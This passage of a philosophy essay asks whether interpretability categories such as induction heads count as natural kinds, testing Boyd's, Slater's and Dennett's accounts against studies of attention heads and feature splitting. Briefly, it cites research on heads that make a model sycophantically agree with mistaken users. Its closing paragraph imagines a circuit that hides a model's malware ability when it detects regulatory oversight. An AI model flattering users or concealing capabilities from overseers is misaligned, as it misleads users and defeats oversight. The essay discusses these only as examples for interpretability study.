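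- The steps of the algorithm can be assigned to the network's layers in the right order.

The second and third assumptions help explain the result. Because a layer still contains the whole input, a complicated enough map can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm, even if the network never does. The map can then produce activations that give the answer the algorithm requires. The match reflects the power of the map, so we learn almost nothing from it about how the network works.

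Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice, including for networks that could not perform the task. They used an algorithm for the indirect-object task that first checks the order of the names and then chooses one. With a non-linear map, language models with random weights passed 100% of the swapping tests. They could also match the algorithm, less accurately, to small trained models that had never learned the task.

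If we defined kinds of circuit by the simpler models they match, and allowed any map from circuit to model, networks that predict repeated text would match the induction graph and every rival graph for the task. Knowing that a network belonged to such a kind would tell us only that it could do the task, so the kind would be barely projectible.

### What could justify a restriction on maps

A realist needs to limit how much computation the map can do, and to justify the limit by facts about the network. The usual choice is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this in a model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the indirect-object task around step 3,000 of training. A powerful non-linear map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, while the success of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.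 But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that this favours linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

The architecture provides a better reason to allow only linear maps. An attention head multiplies the activations it reads by matrices, so a linear map picks out the sort of information that a head can use directly. This is true of transformers whatever anyone wants to explain. But it doesn't justify excluding all non-linear maps, because MLP layers can use information in other forms, and there is growing evidence that networks represent some things non-linearly. Which maps are allowed should depend on what the later parts of the particular network can read.

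Prediction provides another reason. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it mostly failed. A map that captures a variable the network really uses should also work on new names. Realists already use projectibility to separate real kinds from arbitrary ones, so they can apply the same standard to maps without appealing to anyone's purposes. Researchers would still have to decide how different the new cases should be.

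A linear map can pass the swapping test and still pick out a variable the model doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. Nothing else in the model uses this neuron, so it has no effect. But a linear map can combine its direction with another direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined variable can then change "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb. They found similar false features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

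In the imagined case, ordinary inputs reveal the mistake, since replacing "man" with "woman" in the sentence doesn't change the verb. A realist should therefore require each edge to appear in the network's normal operation as well as under swaps. This requirement is harder to apply in general, because the feature is false only if the two directions operate independently, and the paper acknowledges that independence is difficult to define in a deep network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

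Induction heads are less exposed to these problems than most proposed kinds. A transformer explicitly calculates how heavily each head weights each position, so researchers can tell without training a map whether a head attends to what followed an earlier match. They can also check whether it copies by following its output through the model's own weights. They need a map if the real unit is spread over several heads, as Bushnaq and colleagues found for attention to recent tokens, or if they want to know what information the head matches. Classifying a head as an induction head therefore requires fewer assumptions about representation than assigning it to a narrower kind within that category.

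## Applying the stable-property-cluster account of kinds

Boyd and Khalidi look for the causes behind a kind's properties, so anyone who uses their accounts has to decide where those causes end and how finely to describe them. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, proposes leaving the causes out of the definition of a kind. He argues that a category is useful for induction when its properties reliably occur together, whatever keeps them together.

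### Why a kind may not need a mechanism

Slater thinks a homeostatic mechanism isn't sufficient for a kind, partly because of a regress he takes from Craver. On Boyd's account, liver cells form a kind because one kind of mechanism maintains their properties. But the mechanisms in two people's livers are separate, so we need to know what makes them the same kind of mechanism. If the answer is a further mechanism, the same question arises about that one, and if it is that they have the same kinds of parts and activities, we need an account of those kinds.

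This regress is less worrying for neural networks than for livers, because a network's parts are ultimately made up of additions and multiplications, and nobody doubts that two multiplications are operations of the same type. Classification can start from these basic operations, but their types don't determine which combinations of them to group together.

The other difficulty is that mechanisms can fail. Slater has a thermostat in his guest room, which keeps the temperature steady as long as it has power. If the wiring is unreliable, the room may still get too hot or too cold. He could build a robot to switch the thermostat back on, but the robot might break down too. So we can't infer that a cluster of properties is stable just because it has a homeostatic mechanism. We also have to know that the mechanism will keep working.

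He also thinks that kinds don't need such mechanisms, and gives several examples:

- An up quark has a certain charge, spin and mass. Perhaps these occur together simply because of a fundamental law, with no mechanism behind it.
- Two species of fruit fly, *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, look almost identical but don't interbreed. Their genus is plausibly a kind, yet interbreeding can't be what keeps its members alike. They share an ancestor, and little has happened since to make them differ.
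- Natural selection sometimes favours birds with short beaks and birds with long beaks over those in between. It is then pulling the species apart, but a conservationist can still rely on what is known about the species for many years.

A defender of Boyd could answer that the missing mechanism is reproduction, which copies traits fairly accurately. Slater calls this reply ad hoc, because reproduction would count as holding the properties together except when selection or drift separated them.

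A trained neural network resembles the fruit flies in that no process is needed to preserve an induction head. Its weights stay the same unless somebody changes them. The circuit explains why the head both finds the right token and copies it. But the head keeps doing this because nobody has changed the weights, and it would be odd to call that lack of interference a homeostatic mechanism.

### Cliquish stability

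Slater illustrates the stability of a property cluster with a group of five friends. If you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there too. They may all leave in ten minutes, but wherever some of them go, the rest will probably be there. He calls this cliquish stability, and contrasts it with the stability of an individual that keeps its properties for a long time. A protein can lose its characteristic properties when heated and still belong to a stable kind.

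Slater's account suits attention heads well. Xu found that many heads that start as induction heads later become something else, which would count against the kind if its members had to stay in it. Slater's account requires only that a head with some of the typical properties at a given moment is likely to have the others at that moment.

The formal definition covers a cluster of properties $[\Phi]$ and its sub-clusters $[\Phi_1]$, $[\Phi_2]$ and so on. The cluster is cliquishly stable when, for everything $x$ and for many of the sub-clusters,

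$$p \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \big(([\Phi_1]x \Rightarrow [\Phi]x) \wedge ([\Phi_2]x \Rightarrow [\Phi]x) \wedge \dots\big)$$

$$q \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \Big(p \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \big(([\Phi_1]x \Rightarrow [\Phi]x) \wedge ([\Phi_2]x \Rightarrow [\Phi]x) \wedge \dots\big)\Big)$$

and so on for $r$ and further suppositions. The symbols mean the following:

- $[\Phi]x$ means that $x$ has a good many of the properties in the cluster. It needn't have all of them, but one is too few.
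- A sub-cluster contains some of the properties but not all. "Some" means more than one here, as it does in ordinary speech.
- $\Rightarrow$ means that having the sub-cluster makes it probable that $x$ has the cluster. It doesn't mean that the sub-cluster causes the rest.
- $\wedge$ means "and".
- $p \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow}$ means "if $p$ had been the case, it would have been true that". The second line adds another change on top of $p$, so the properties have to stay together through combinations of changes.

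Slater puts three conditions on the suppositions $p$, $q$ and $r$. They must be consistent with the properties clustering, since no cluster could survive the supposition that it doesn't exist. They must also be consistent with the laws of nature. Finally, they must be relevant to the inquiry, and researchers' interests help determine what is relevant.

An example he borrows from the philosopher Marc Lange shows why he needs the last condition. Lange reports that people of entirely Native American descent have blood type O or A, because the small group from which they descend happened not to carry the allele for type B. A slightly warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have changed this. But the generalisation is stable enough for medicine. A doctor in an emergency room can rely on it because it would still be true whatever drug the doctor gave and however long the ambulance took.

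### What a field decides

A field's interests affect the definition in more than one way. According to Slater, fields can differ over how many properties a kind needs, how tightly they must cluster, how probable the whole cluster must be given part of it, and which suppositions are relevant. Physicists may expect every electron to have every property of the kind, while biologists accept many exceptions. He concludes that a category can be a natural kind for one domain of inquiry but not for another.

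He also makes kinds relative to physical context. The properties of a type of cell may cluster in a living body but not in a Petri dish. This dependence is different because researchers decide only whether the dish matters to their field, and must find out by experiment whether the properties stay together in it.

Attention heads give a similar example. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that make a model agree with a user's mistaken opinion. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they found a small group of "opinion heads" that carry the user's stated answer forward before the model retrieves its own. Eight of the ten heads with the largest effects on multiple-choice questions were also in the top ten on open-ended questions. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads was responsible for the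 change of answer. A researcher studying stated opinions therefore has a category that holds across question formats, while a researcher studying every way users push a model off a correct answer does not.

### A test for attention heads

Researchers can apply the definition to heads by measuring several properties separately, working out how well some predict the rest, and repeating the measurements under other conditions.

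Suppose a model has 1,000 attention heads. Of these, 100 copy the token they attend to, and 40 match prefixes, that is, they attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Of the 40 that match prefixes, 36 also copy. The probability that a prefix-matching head copies is therefore 0.9, compared with 0.1 for heads in general. If the two properties were independent, we would expect only four heads to have both.

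The comparison with the base rate is essential, although the formal definition doesn't mention it. If we used a weaker test for copying, which 900 of the 1,000 heads passed, 36 out of 40 would be exactly what we would expect by chance. This could easily happen in practice. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* cites an experiment in which researchers removed heads in order, starting with the weakest copiers, and the model's total capacity to copy fell almost linearly from the start. The result therefore depends on where we set the threshold for copying.

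With the original figures, only 36 of the 100 copying heads match, so copying predicts matching less reliably than matching predicts copying. This doesn't prevent the account from applying, because Slater's sub-clusters contain more than one property. Suppose we add a third property, that ablating the head raises the model's error on repeated text, and that 34 heads have all three.

| Two properties the head has | Heads with both | Heads that also have the third | Probability |
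|---|---|---|---|
| Matching and copying | 36 | 34 | 0.94 |
| Matching and an effect on error | 35 | 34 | 0.97 |
| Copying and an effect on error | 38 | 34 | 0.89 |

Copying alone is a poor guide, but any two of the properties are a good guide to the third. (Here a head has the cluster only if it has all three properties. If two were enough, each inference would be trivial.)

Suppose these figures come from ordinary prose, and that when the model runs on computer code, only 24 of the 40 matching heads copy, so the probability that a matching head copies falls to 0.6. If 100 heads in total still copy, 0.6 is six times the base rate, and the properties remain associated. But anyone who needs a probability of at least 0.8 can no longer rely on the category.

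Whether code counts as a relevant context depends on the purpose of the work. An engineer checking a programming assistant has to consider it, but a researcher studying how models quote novels can ignore it. Averaging still requires a choice about how much code to include. If nine-tenths of the text is prose, the average is 0.87, which passes, but if only half is, the average drops to 0.75, which fails. Slater's definition doesn't use an average. It requires the cluster to hold up under each relevant supposition, so a single relevant context can rule it out.

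The researcher and the engineer agree about both probabilities. They disagree only over whether to call the heads a kind, and neither can be judged mistaken until they say what they want to infer. However, the 12 heads that stop copying may share some other feature. If they do, researchers could divide the category in two and predict each part's behavior well in both contexts. They should look for such a feature before attributing the disagreement to different interests.

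### Do the properties of circuits recur?

Interpretability researchers have mostly asked a related question, whether the same parts appear in different networks. Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that they do, based on a few visual features, and this claim is known as the universality hypothesis. Its best-known support is Olsson and colleagues' 2022 work on induction heads.

Universality and Slater's cliquish stability can each occur without the other. Gold would be just as good a kind if most planets had none, because its status depends on whether a thing with some of gold's properties has the others. Conversely, every network might contain heads that pass some test but have nothing else in common. Evidence that a part recurs across networks therefore supports cliquish stability only if several properties recur together.

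Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits for four simple tasks through the training of the Pythia language models, which have public checkpoints. The models had between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. In most of them, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, about when the models learned the indirect-object task. Individual heads later lost these roles and others took over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. It was also similar in models of very different sizes.

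This is what we would expect of a cliquishly stable kind that gains and loses members. But some properties varied. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of words that have already appeared, hurt GPT-2's performance on the indirect-object task but helped Pythia's.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five ways in which circuits in two models can correspond:

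- They perform the same function.
- They sit in similar positions, such as the middle layers.
- They develop at similar points in training.
- They have similar relations to other components.
- They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

This is a useful list of candidate properties for a cluster. Trott considers induction heads promising because they seem to correspond in the first four ways. The fourth adds little, though, because he treats working with a previous-token head as part of the definition of an induction head.

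He examined the position and development of attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly every case. A curve based only on the number of steps accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the previous token. Larger models developed such heads somewhat earlier and more sharply. The heads' positions varied much more, so the cluster seems to include timing but not exact location.

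Both studies looked for types that researchers had already named, so they can't rule out that people find what they test for. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared heads without using named types. They trained 26 transformer designs, most of them 50 times from different seeds, and compared what the heads attended to on the same prompts. They matched every head in one model with the most similar head in the same layer of another and scored their similarity, where 1 means that the two attend identically.

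In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Scores also fell as prompts got longer. In deeper models, a version of the training algorithm that limits the growth of weights made heads more reproducible and barely affected how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues conclude that universality is a matter of degree.

The high scores in early layers may be partly misleading. Heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than heads in the middle do, so close matches for them are easier to find in another model. The low scores in the middle are hard to interpret, because two heads could do the same job on relevant text and behave differently on other text. Still, if every head belonged to a sharply defined type that training always produced, we would expect higher scores than these.

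Other evidence comes from different families of models. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that earlier researchers found successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or 3 into 4, in several large language models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and found a head in each with a matching score between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. But ablating the top head made copying significantly worse in only three models, and the effect was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 family. Backup heads may explain this, but a high matching score still did not reliably predict the effect of removing that one head.

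The most direct evidence of clustering comes from Feucht and colleagues, who distinguished two types of induction. They measured separately where each head attends and what it copies. Heads that copy whole words or concepts tended to attend to the last token of the relevant word, while heads that copy tokens tended to attend to the next token. The researchers compared the two types in Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and found a few heads in each model that did both. The clusters therefore overlap, which Slater's account allows.

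### What convergence can show

Many researchers find it natural to argue that, because networks with different random starting weights develop similar parts without anyone designing them, those parts probably reflect divisions that exist regardless of what anyone wants to explain.

The obvious reply is that the networks aren't independent. All the Pythia models learned from the same text with nearly the same architecture, and language models in general learn from human writing, which is very repetitive. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) cites evidence that in-context learning depends on such features of the data, including the tendency of words to appear in bursts, and finds that a longer context delays the appearance of induction heads. Trott observes that keeping track of earlier tokens is an intuitive way to predict the next one. Networks with similar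 tasks, architectures and training data could develop similar mechanisms for those reasons alone.

*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) shows how much the architecture matters. It describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in component for copying from the context. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models did, but developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13–15 in the ordinary ones. A built-in ability to copy apparently removes much of the reason for a network to develop induction heads.

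This refutes the claim that any sufficiently capable network must contain many induction heads, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that they are a kind. Animals of one species also resemble one another because they share ancestors and an environment, and we don't conclude from this that the species is unreal. A common cause is a good reason to expect new members to resemble known ones, provided that the same cause produced them. We can therefore generalize what we know about induction heads to other ordinary transformers trained on text, but should be more careful about networks with different designs or training data.

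A better objection is that convergence on a useful function supports few inferences. Birds and bats both have wings because wings are good for flying, but a biologist can't infer from a bird's wing that a bat's will have feathers. If induction heads recur only because copying is useful, we can predict that a new model will copy, and perhaps little else. The shared timing is therefore important, because two networks could copy equally well but learn to do so at quite different points.

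It is also unclear how far the convergence extends. *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, a conference abstract, describes training variants of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differ only in their seeds, data order or data subsets. The variants' outputs differed but grew more similar during training. Similar outputs don't imply similar mechanisms, and the abstract treats the universality of the mechanisms as still to be shown.

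### New properties and changing conditions

Onishi and Serpico object that Slater's account leaves out part of how scientists make inductions. In 2013, biologists found that a young planthopper insect has tiny gears on its hind legs, which synchronise the legs when it jumps. It was reasonable to expect the same gears in other young planthoppers, because something so complicated is unlikely to be an accident. But the gears weren't among the known properties of the kind. A stable cluster of known properties gives no reason to think that a newly discovered property belongs to it, whereas a shared cause does.

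Slater could appeal to experience at a higher level. Newly discovered anatomical features of insects have usually turned out to be common to the species, so the gears probably are too. Onishi and Serpico reply that the gears might instead reveal a new kind within the same group, and that we can't tell which from the cluster alone.

Past observations support predictions about induction heads less well than predictions about insects. Yin and Steinhardt's results on larger models went against the early expectation that these heads were mainly responsible for in-context learning. Knowledge of the circuit is a better guide. Given how the circuit works, we shouldn't expect induction heads in a standard one-layer transformer, even if nobody has examined one. We couldn't get this prediction from a list of properties that had occurred together so far.

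Their other objection is that one kind can have different properties under different conditions. Solid gold and molten gold share few easily observed properties. Slater could list a cluster for each temperature, but he would still need to explain what makes solid and molten gold two states of one substance rather than two substances. Khalidi's account explains this by tracing both clusters to the same atomic structure.

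The effects of induction heads also vary with context. The heads supply the answer when a string repeats, but in the indirect-object task they supply only a pointer to a position. A researcher who saw only these effects might assign them to two types of head, but the wiring shows that one operation produces both. Slater could add facts about the wiring to the cluster, but as Onishi and Serpico point out, his account would then be very similar to Khalidi's.

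### Explaining and categorising

In *The causal structure of natural kinds*, Lemeire accepts that stable clustering is enough to account for projectibility. But he argues that scientists also use kinds to explain and classify things, and that both uses depend on how a kind's properties cause one another.

If someone asks why a certain material can't be turned into a gas, "because it is a polymer" is a good answer. Polymers consist of long molecular chains that break up before they can evaporate, and this is the only cause of the property we associate with polymers. By contrast, in a model of major depression from *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, either a depressed mood or feelings of guilt can lead to suicidal thoughts. If we say that a patient has these thoughts because of depression, we haven't said which of these caused them. This would be true even if every patient had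 every symptom, which would make the cluster perfectly stable.

Lemeire's causal homogeneity requirement is that belonging to a kind explains a property only if the property has no more than one cause within that kind. Induction heads meet this requirement for some properties. If a model's score for a token rose because an induction head copied it, the cause is the same however the head found the token. But if some induction heads match labels left by a previous-token head and others count positions, "because it is an induction head" is a worse explanation of how a head found the right position.

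The requirement doesn't remove the problem of grain. If we described a depressed mood and feelings of guilt together as "negative emotion", there would be one cause. We could also divide the polymer's single cause by chain length. Lemeire shows that a cluster theory omits something explanations need, but adding causal structure brings back the choice Slater had hoped to avoid.

Slater argues that when we categorise a thing, we usually want to know whether it has the kind's core properties, not whether it has the whole cluster. A doctor who diagnoses an infection from two symptoms wants to know whether the microbe is present, and cares much less whether the patient will develop all the other symptoms. In his notation, the useful inference runs from $[\Phi_1]x$ to the core properties alone.

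Absent properties also matter. Suppose that in some kind $P_1$ causes $P_2$, which causes $P_3$, which causes $P_4$, and that $P_1$ defines the kind. If we find $P_3$ and $P_4$ without $P_2$, we should suspect that something other than $P_1$ produced them. Lemeire cites psychological evidence that people reason this way, and argues that a cluster theory can't account for it. Similarly, an attention head that copies a token and raises its score, but doesn't attend to what followed an earlier match, is more likely to be a name mover or some other copying head than a defective induction head.

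### Three verdicts on induction heads

| Account | What makes a kind | Verdict on induction heads | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | A mechanism that holds a cluster of properties together | A kind in finished networks, where the circuit explains why matching and copying occur together | The boundary and grain of the mechanism, and whether training history counts |
| Khalidi | Core properties that cause many others | A modest kind, with far fewer known effects than gold and some exceptions | Which properties to put in the graph, and for what domain |
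| Slater | Properties that reliably indicate one another | Probably a kind for ordinary transformers trained on text, though its effects vary between models | How reliable the inferences must be, and in which contexts |

The entry for Slater is the most provisional of the three, but the easiest to check. Researchers could measure how strongly each head matches and copies, when it formed, and what ablating it does, across a few dozen models, including some trained on unusual data or built with unusual architectures. They could then publish how often heads with any two of these properties have the others. People with different purposes could apply their own thresholds to the same figures.

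## Judging whether dependence on interests makes a kind less real

On Boyd's, Khalidi's and Slater's accounts, somebody still has to choose a grain, a domain or a standard of reliability. Several philosophers, including Boyd, accept that kinds depend on interests but deny that this makes them any less real. On their view, the need for such a choice would not make kinds of circuit partly invented.

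### What a purpose leaves to the world

Boyd's accommodation thesis holds that induction succeeds because we can "accommodate our inductive practices to the causal factors that sustain them" (quoted in Onishi and Serpico). Researchers in a field choose which questions to answer, and the causal structure of the world determines which categories help answer them.

A cook who sorts wild mushrooms to avoid poisoning the guests has chosen a purpose, but sorting by colour won't serve it, however convenient. Similarly, a researcher who wants to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted passages could sort attention heads by layer or by how well they match and copy tokens. Ablation will show which grouping picks out the heads responsible for the reproduction, and the researcher's preferences don't affect the result.

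Onishi and Serpico conclude that interest-relativity leads to pluralism, not relativism. Nature has no ready-made taxonomy until somebody specifies an interest, but it limits which taxonomies can serve that interest. This gives realists facts about which groupings serve which purposes, and those facts don't change when people change their minds. It doesn't give them a list of kinds that holds regardless of anyone's interests, which many of them wanted.

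Realists disagree about whether some of these groupings are more natural than others. Dupré says naturalness comes in degrees, depending on how far a kind's members share a common essence. The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty replies that any classification based on real properties is as objective as any other, and accepts that even sorting objects by mass alone could produce natural kinds. On his view, sorting attention heads by the total size of their weights is as objective as sorting them by whether they perform induction. This is true in the undisputed sense that the weights have those sizes whatever anyone thinks, but it doesn't explain why researchers care about one grouping and ignore the other. To explain that, Chakravartty would have to appeal to the other properties that tend to accompany induction and the causal relations among them.

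Onishi and Serpico think a view this permissive misses what people often mean when they call a category unreal. Echizen crab and Matsuba crab differ greatly in taste and price, but it is widely known in Japan that they belong to one species and that their names only indicate where boats land them. People who call the distinction artificial mean that it serves a very particular purpose. They don't deny that the crabs come from different places, or that diners have a use for the names. Nor can they simply mean that crabs of one brand have little in common, because those crabs share more properties, such as a characteristic flavour, than members of the species as a whole do.

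### Kinds that serve many inquirers

Franklin-Hall argues that natural kinds are categories that serve a wide range of inquirers, including some whose aims and mental abilities differ from ours. Jewellers, chemists and electricians all use the category "gold", for example, while few people other than diners and fishmongers need "Echizen crab". She calls natural kinds bottlenecks because these different inquirers converge on them. On this view, whether a kind is natural depends on inquirers in general but not on any one of them.

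Induction heads do fairly well by this standard. The category is useful to researchers who study verbatim copying, how a model identifies an indirect object, or why some abilities appear suddenly in training. It is less useful than people once expected for studying how large models learn a task from examples. By contrast, a category such as "heads that scored above 0.7 on our prompts" may be useful only to the team that wrote the prompts.

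It is hard to say which inquirers should count. Interpretability researchers read the same papers and often reuse the same tests, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between jewellers and chemists. At the other extreme, an inquirer who could follow every weight at once could predict a network's output without sorting attention heads into kinds. Franklin-Hall's account therefore needs some limit on the range of inquirers, and we would presumably have to set it. But a category that serves many purposes should still qualify if we changed the limit moderately, whereas one designed for a single study probably would not.

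### Whether such kinds can settle disputes

Craver has a different worry. If convention helps determine what counts as a mechanism, he doubts that Boyd's account can objectively settle scientists' disagreements about which kinds their field should recognise. Machery and Weiskopf's stalemate over concepts illustrates the problem. In interpretability, one laboratory might treat function-vector heads as a single kind while another divides them into writers, which support the right answer, and cancellers, which push against it. If the laboratories have different purposes, Boyd's account may support both classifications and leave the dispute unresolved.

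Many scientific disputes, however, are between people who share the same interest. If both laboratories want to know which heads they can remove without making the model less accurate, an experiment can show that one of them is wrong to classify the heads as one kind. Craver is right that scientists can't use a theory of kinds to decide what to care about. This makes the theory less useful to them, but it doesn't show that the kinds are unreal.

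### One scheme for the mind, or several

In *Categorizing the Mental*, Hochstein argues that even a single science needs several ways of classifying the same things. He is replying to philosophers who want psychology to drop categories that don't match the mind's real divisions. One of them, Paul Griffiths, compares "emotion" to "jade", a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Geologists have to study the two separately, and Griffiths thinks psychologists should likewise study several unrelated kinds of state instead of "emotion". Machery makes a similar case against "concept".

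Griffiths accepts that different sciences may need different categories. "Domestic pet" is a poor category for a physiologist but possibly a good one for a theory of domestication. Hochstein replies that aims vary just as much within a science. Physicists treat water as a collection of particles when they study diffusion, and as a continuous fluid when they study its flow through pipes. A 1984 neurophysiology textbook draws a nerve cell as an electrical circuit with a battery to help students understand its electrical properties, although the cell contains no actual battery.

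This is a good reply to anyone who would drop a category because it isn't a natural kind. "Induction head" could remain a useful term even if the heads it covers turned out to be as different as jadeite and nephrite. But the reply isn't an argument that there are many sets of natural kinds. Hochstein allows that water may really be a collection of particles, and says that the value of the continuous-fluid model doesn't depend on whether it picks out natural kinds. A realist can agree and reserve "natural kind" for a smaller group of categories.

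A realist could go further and count some of these useful categories as kinds. Water and light oil consist of different molecules, but an engineer can predict how either will flow through a pipe from its density and viscosity. Because "viscous fluid" supports induction about flow, just as "water" does about chemical reactions, it looks more like a coarser-grained kind than a convenient fiction.

### Dennett's real patterns

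Dennett's idea of a real pattern falls between Craver's position and a stricter realism. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. An arrangement of five squares called a glider reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. The squares only turn on and off, and none of them moves. But someone who thinks in terms of gliders can predict where the shape will be after 400 steps, as long as it doesn't run into anything, without working out the states of individual squares.

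The example suits neural networks because the question about kinds remains even when every detail of the grid is known. Dennett answers that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anybody has found that description. He also allows that the same data can contain several real patterns, since two observers can reasonably make different trade-offs between simplicity and accuracy.

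For example, suppose we record which of 1,024 positions an attention head reads from most strongly on each of 1,000 occasions. A complete list takes 10 bits per occasion, or 10,000 bits in total. A rule that predicts the position can shorten the record, because we then need to list only the exceptions. Each exception takes about 20 bits, 10 to identify the occasion and 10 to give the correct position.

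| Rule | Bits to state the rule | Exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head reads what followed an earlier match | 100 | 100 | 2,100 |
| The same, with extra conditions for punctuation and distance | 600 | 75 | 2,100 |
| The head reads the token that comes first in the alphabet | 100 | 990 | 19,900 |

The first two rules compress the data equally well. A researcher who wants a quick forecast will prefer the first, and one who wants fewer mistakes will prefer the second. On Dennett's view, there doesn't have to be a further fact about which rule describes what the head is really doing. The third rule is longer than the list it was supposed to replace, so it doesn't describe a pattern, whatever the researcher's purpose.

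This account explains how interests can matter even if kinds aren't made up. But it doesn't ensure that there are few real patterns, which a realist about kinds needs. It also has the problem that the length of a description depends on the language. Franklin-Hall's standard could narrow these patterns down to those that are useful to many inquirers.

### The argument against one true decomposition

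Iwan Williams and colleagues apply pluralism to neural networks in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They object to the assumption that a network has one natural decomposition, independent of what anyone wants to explain.

1. Biologists find mechanisms at many levels. A neuron's firing is a single activity in the mechanism of a brain circuit, but it also has a mechanism of its own, in which ion channels open and close.
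2. No level has a special claim to be the mechanistic one, and lower levels are not more real than higher ones.
3. Which level matters most depends largely on what researchers want to do. Controlling a model's outputs, understanding how it generalises and detecting deception may require different decompositions.
4. Researchers should therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in different contexts, and not by how well it mirrors the network's one real structure.

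The third step relies on explanatory pluralism, the view that science often needs several models that divide the same phenomena in different ways and suit different aims.

A realist can accept the first two steps and still resist the conclusion. The body contains organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one, but it doesn't follow that the boundary between two cells depends on what a biologist wants to know. A network could likewise have many levels, each with fixed divisions between its parts. A complete description would then include the parts at every level and how they fit together, and researchers would choose only which level to study.

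To rule this out, Williams and colleagues would need two decompositions at the same level that cut across each other, with nothing in the network to favour either. Their definition of pluralism mentions models that cut across one another, but the biological example is of mechanisms nested inside mechanisms. Classifying attention heads by present function and by training history would be a better example, since those groupings cut across each other. The best candidates for dividing a single network into parts are probably cases where separate training runs produce the same subspace but different axes within it.

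Levels of mechanism also don't fit feature splitting very well, which Williams and colleagues use as their main example from interpretability. Ion channels are parts of a neuron, and their combined activity makes it fire. But when a larger dictionary replaces a feature for base64 text with separate features for letters and digits, the new features are more specific versions of the old one, not parts that work together to produce it. They are related to it as dachshunds are to dogs, and realists already accept kinds that are nested in this way.

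The conclusion is also more compatible with realism than it sounds. A decomposition that supports accurate predictions and successful interventions in many contexts presumably does so because it matches something in the network, as Boyd would say. Williams and colleagues cite causal abstraction as a recent development in the spirit of pluralism. It allows descriptions at several levels, but interventions on each description must match interventions on the network, so a realist who believes in many levels can also accept it.

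Their criticism works best against the narrower assumption that only one level, or one dictionary size, can be correct. Researchers who assume this may spend years trying to eliminate a difference they should expect.

### What the disagreement changes in practice

The clearest case is feature splitting, where two dictionaries divide a feature differently. If the network has a single list of true features, at least one dictionary must be wrong, and researchers should look for a better method. If both can be correct, splitting isn't a failure in itself. But pluralism shouldn't excuse every anomaly. Absorption, where a general feature misses cases it should cover, is an error for any purpose. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need to separate real obstacles from "mere artifacts of explanatory schemes".

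The dispute also affects what researchers should expect when they move to another model. Suppose one team finds that ablating induction heads makes a model paraphrase, and another team fails to find the effect in a second model. Someone who thinks induction heads are a natural kind should treat this as a problem. The second team may have missed some heads, or the category may be worse than it seemed. A pluralist can say that the category suits the first model but not the second. That may be true, but if pluralists say it only after a failure, no result could count against their view. It would be better to state beforehand which models the category covers and which inferences it should support.

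Some findings can transfer between models without relying on a natural kind. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the model it came from. Fine-tuning reused functions that the neurons had acquired in earlier training, and comparing the two versions helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A finding about one of these neurons can carry over because the fine-tuned model inherited the neuron. Separately trained models have no such link, so a finding can carry over between them only if their parts are similar, and projectible categories are needed for this kind of transfer.

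Purposes can also divide a category that has a single mechanism. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that conceal information. One hides a model's ability to write malware when the model detects regulatory oversight, another withholds public figures' home addresses, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Standard methods might label all three "deceptive". A developer should probably remove the first and keep the other two, but this doesn't show that the circuits work differently. If they suppress information in the same way, they could belong to one kind of mechanism, and a detector built to find that mechanism would flag all three, so the developer would also need ethical distinctions to decide which to remove.

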